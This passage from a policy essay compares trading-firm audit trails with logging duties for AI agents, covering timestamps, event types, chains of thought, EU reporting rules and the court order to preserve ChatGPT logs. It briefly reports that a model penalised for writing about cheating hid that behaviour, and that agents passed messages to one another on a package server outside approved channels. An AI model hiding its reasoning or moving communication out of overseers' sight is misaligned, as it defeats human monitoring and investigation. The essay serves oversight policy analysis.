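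AI operators' clocks could be much less accurate than trading firms' clocks. A model call usually takes seconds, so a clock within a second of official time would be enough for most incidents involving one agent. Recording a time for every entry would matter more. The investigators at OpenAI could have skipped most of their timeline work if the transcripts had included those times.

The comparison is weaker on which events to record. An order can go through only a few kinds of event, each with a few known fields, such as price and quantity. A similar list for agents would be easy to write, with entries for model calls, tool calls, results, approvals, memory writes, delegation and changes to the context, but a single entry can contain almost anything. If an agent can use a command line, one tool call can start a script that changes 500 supplier records, and an investigator would learn very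 little from a field that reads "ran a command".

A fixed list of event types would still help people find records. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared searches of structured fields with plain text searches on invented agent logs. When they looked for decisions made under the agent's safety rules, every result of the structured search was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the text search's results. For delegated tasks, 7.7% of the text search's results were relevant. A law could therefore reasonably fix the types of event and require the full text of each, without trying to define in advance everything an agent might do.

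### Phone calls and chains of thought

A trader's recorded phone calls are more like a model's context than its chain of thought, because they show what the trader heard and said. No rule makes traders write down what they were thinking, and regulators infer intentions from what a trader had been told and then did. An investigator with an agent's full context can infer the agent's intentions in the same way, and may have a more complete record, because a trader may also have overheard something that no system recorded.

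The chain of thought is another source of evidence, one that finance has never had. Building a legal duty around it would be unwise because it may not reflect the model's actual reasoning and the operator often can't read it. If regulators punished companies for what a chain of thought contained, companies might also train their models to write reasoning that looks harmless, and investigators would lose their best clue to what the model was doing. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning led it to hide the behaviour.

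The messages that OpenAI's agents left one another on the package server closely resemble traders' use of private phones. A rule that covered only approved channels would have missed most of what those agents told each other. Agents can use any shared file or web page to pass messages, so the logging has to cover everything each agent reads and writes.

### The other side's copy

If a broker deletes an order from its own records, the exchange still has a copy. AI agents' logs can seldom be checked against an outside copy like this. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that the usual monitoring tools are designed for a setting where one party produces the log, reads it and can change it. That works for fixing faults, but not for settling a dispute in which the same party might be liable.

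How serious this is depends on the tool. A bank keeps its own record of payments and has legal reasons to. A small website may keep nothing, and if an agent edits a file on the company's own disk, there is no second party to keep a record. Giving an outsider a digest of the log only partly makes up for the lack of a second record.

Trading rules are also easier to enforce, because they apply to a few thousand licensed firms. Regulators inspect these firms and can revoke their licences. Anyone with a credit card can run an agent, so a duty copied from finance would mostly bind companies that already have compliance departments, and regulators would struggle even to list the others.

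### Agents inside trading firms

EU rules already require an investment firm's transaction reports to identify the person or algorithm that made each investment decision and the one responsible for carrying it out. The firm must give each algorithm an identifier that is unique to its set of code or trading strategy, and may not reuse that identifier for another.

Suppose a fund manager's agent reads company news, decides to buy a share, and passes the order to an ordinary execution program. The report would contain one code for the agent and another for the program, so a regulator could see that the agent had made the decision. If a person and a program both took part in carrying out a trade, the firm uses criteria it set in advance to decide which was primarily responsible, and the report names only that one.

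The code identifies an agent less clearly than it identifies an ordinary program. An agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, its memory and the language model, any of which can change while the software stays the same. If the provider replaces the model overnight, the firm might report the same code the next day for what is effectively a different decision-maker. EU rules on automated trading require firms to record material changes to their trading software, including who made and approved each one, but a firm can't record a change it never learned of. Reporting the exact model version and a digest of the instructions along with the code would solve most of this problem.

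The American and British regulators have so far applied existing rules to agents. In the United States, FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority the user intended, and that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentioned storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version a firm used and when. The report creates no new duties.

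The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including those that hold named senior managers responsible for parts of a firm. In January 2026, a committee of MPs criticised British financial authorities for taking a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for guidance on accountability by the end of 2026. The same month, the FCA opened a review of how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for consumers.

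Relying on existing rules makes sense for deciding who is responsible, because a firm can't avoid its duties by delegating a trade to software. It works less well for record-keeping, because if two of a firm's agents discuss a trade before one of them places it, it is unclear whether their messages are business communications that the firm must keep. An investigator would want those messages, and regulators could settle the question with brief guidance.

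### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The best-known attempt to force an AI company to keep its logs came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for using their articles, and they wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise delete.

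The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days, and requests that developers sent through its programming interface. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the business and university versions. It also did not affect developers with zero-retention contracts, because OpenAI never stored their text.

The publishers worried that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence. OpenAI replied that there was no good reason to believe this. It objected that the order made it break its promises to hundreds of millions of users, might conflict with privacy laws, and would take a lot of engineering work. Individual users also tried to object, and the judge turned them down. A district judge upheld the order in June.

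In October 2025 the court released OpenAI, by agreement, from the duty to preserve new conversations from 26 September onwards. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order and continue preserving the logs of certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

In November the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The sampled conversations took place between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order. The months of blanket preservation therefore added nothing to the sample, although they affected nearly every ordinary ChatGPT user.

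The order was so broad because the publishers couldn't say in advance which conversations mattered. Someone investigating an agent usually knows which records to keep. Once the real supplier complains, the company knows which payment was wrong, which run made it and when, so it can preserve that run and a few related records. A narrow hold like this raises far fewer privacy objections, but it works only if someone notices the harm before the ordinary retention period ends.

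### Should the duties be stricter?

The main reason for stricter duties is that the records could often embarrass the party that decides whether to keep them. An operator with default telemetry settings and a zero-retention contract has almost nothing to show an investigator, and that is usually lawful today. The outside investigators of the 2026 incidents depended on what the companies were willing to share. Current laws rely on reports that the companies write themselves, which nobody can check properly without the underlying records.

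Experience in finance also suggests that waiting is risky. The exchanges did not complete the Consolidated Audit Trail until fourteen years after the crash that prompted it. Logging rules for agents could start smaller, because the records can stay with the operator.

Privacy is probably the best argument against such rules, since full contexts contain so much of other people's data. Pustozerova and colleagues report experts' concerns that incident reports could leak such data and that attackers could target the reporting systems themselves. A small firm that uses an agent to sort its mail may find it easier to do without a year of logs than to protect them.

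Detailed rules may also become outdated. A rule written in 2024 might have required every log to include the model's temperature, a setting that Anthropic's newest interface no longer accepts. The EU has already had to postpone the duties it imposes because the standards were late. And costs can far exceed the estimate, as they did for the Consolidated Audit Trail.

Some would rather rely on liability, expecting companies to keep good records in case they need them in court. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software. If someone makes a plausible claim for an injury, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. But the company has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a company that never kept the log may be better off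 than one that did. The rules also protect only individuals, so they would not help the company that paid the false invoice.

The case for stricter duties seems strong for agents that can move money or change systems other people rely on, and weak for other agents. The AI Act applies according to an agent's purpose, so it covers a hiring agent that only ranks applications but not an invoice agent with access to the company's bank account. A duty based on what an agent can do would fit better. It could require operators to keep the text of each model call and tool result for a year, with a request number that the receiving system also records, and to suspend deletion when they suspect an incident. Standards bodies could set the format, and the model's provider, rather than the operator, could be required to preserve the chain of thought on request.

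The EU wouldn't need a new law to improve the logs of hiring agents and other systems the Act already covers. The European logging standard is still a draft, so before the duties start in December 2027 it could be expanded to cover tool calls, memory writes and changes to the context.
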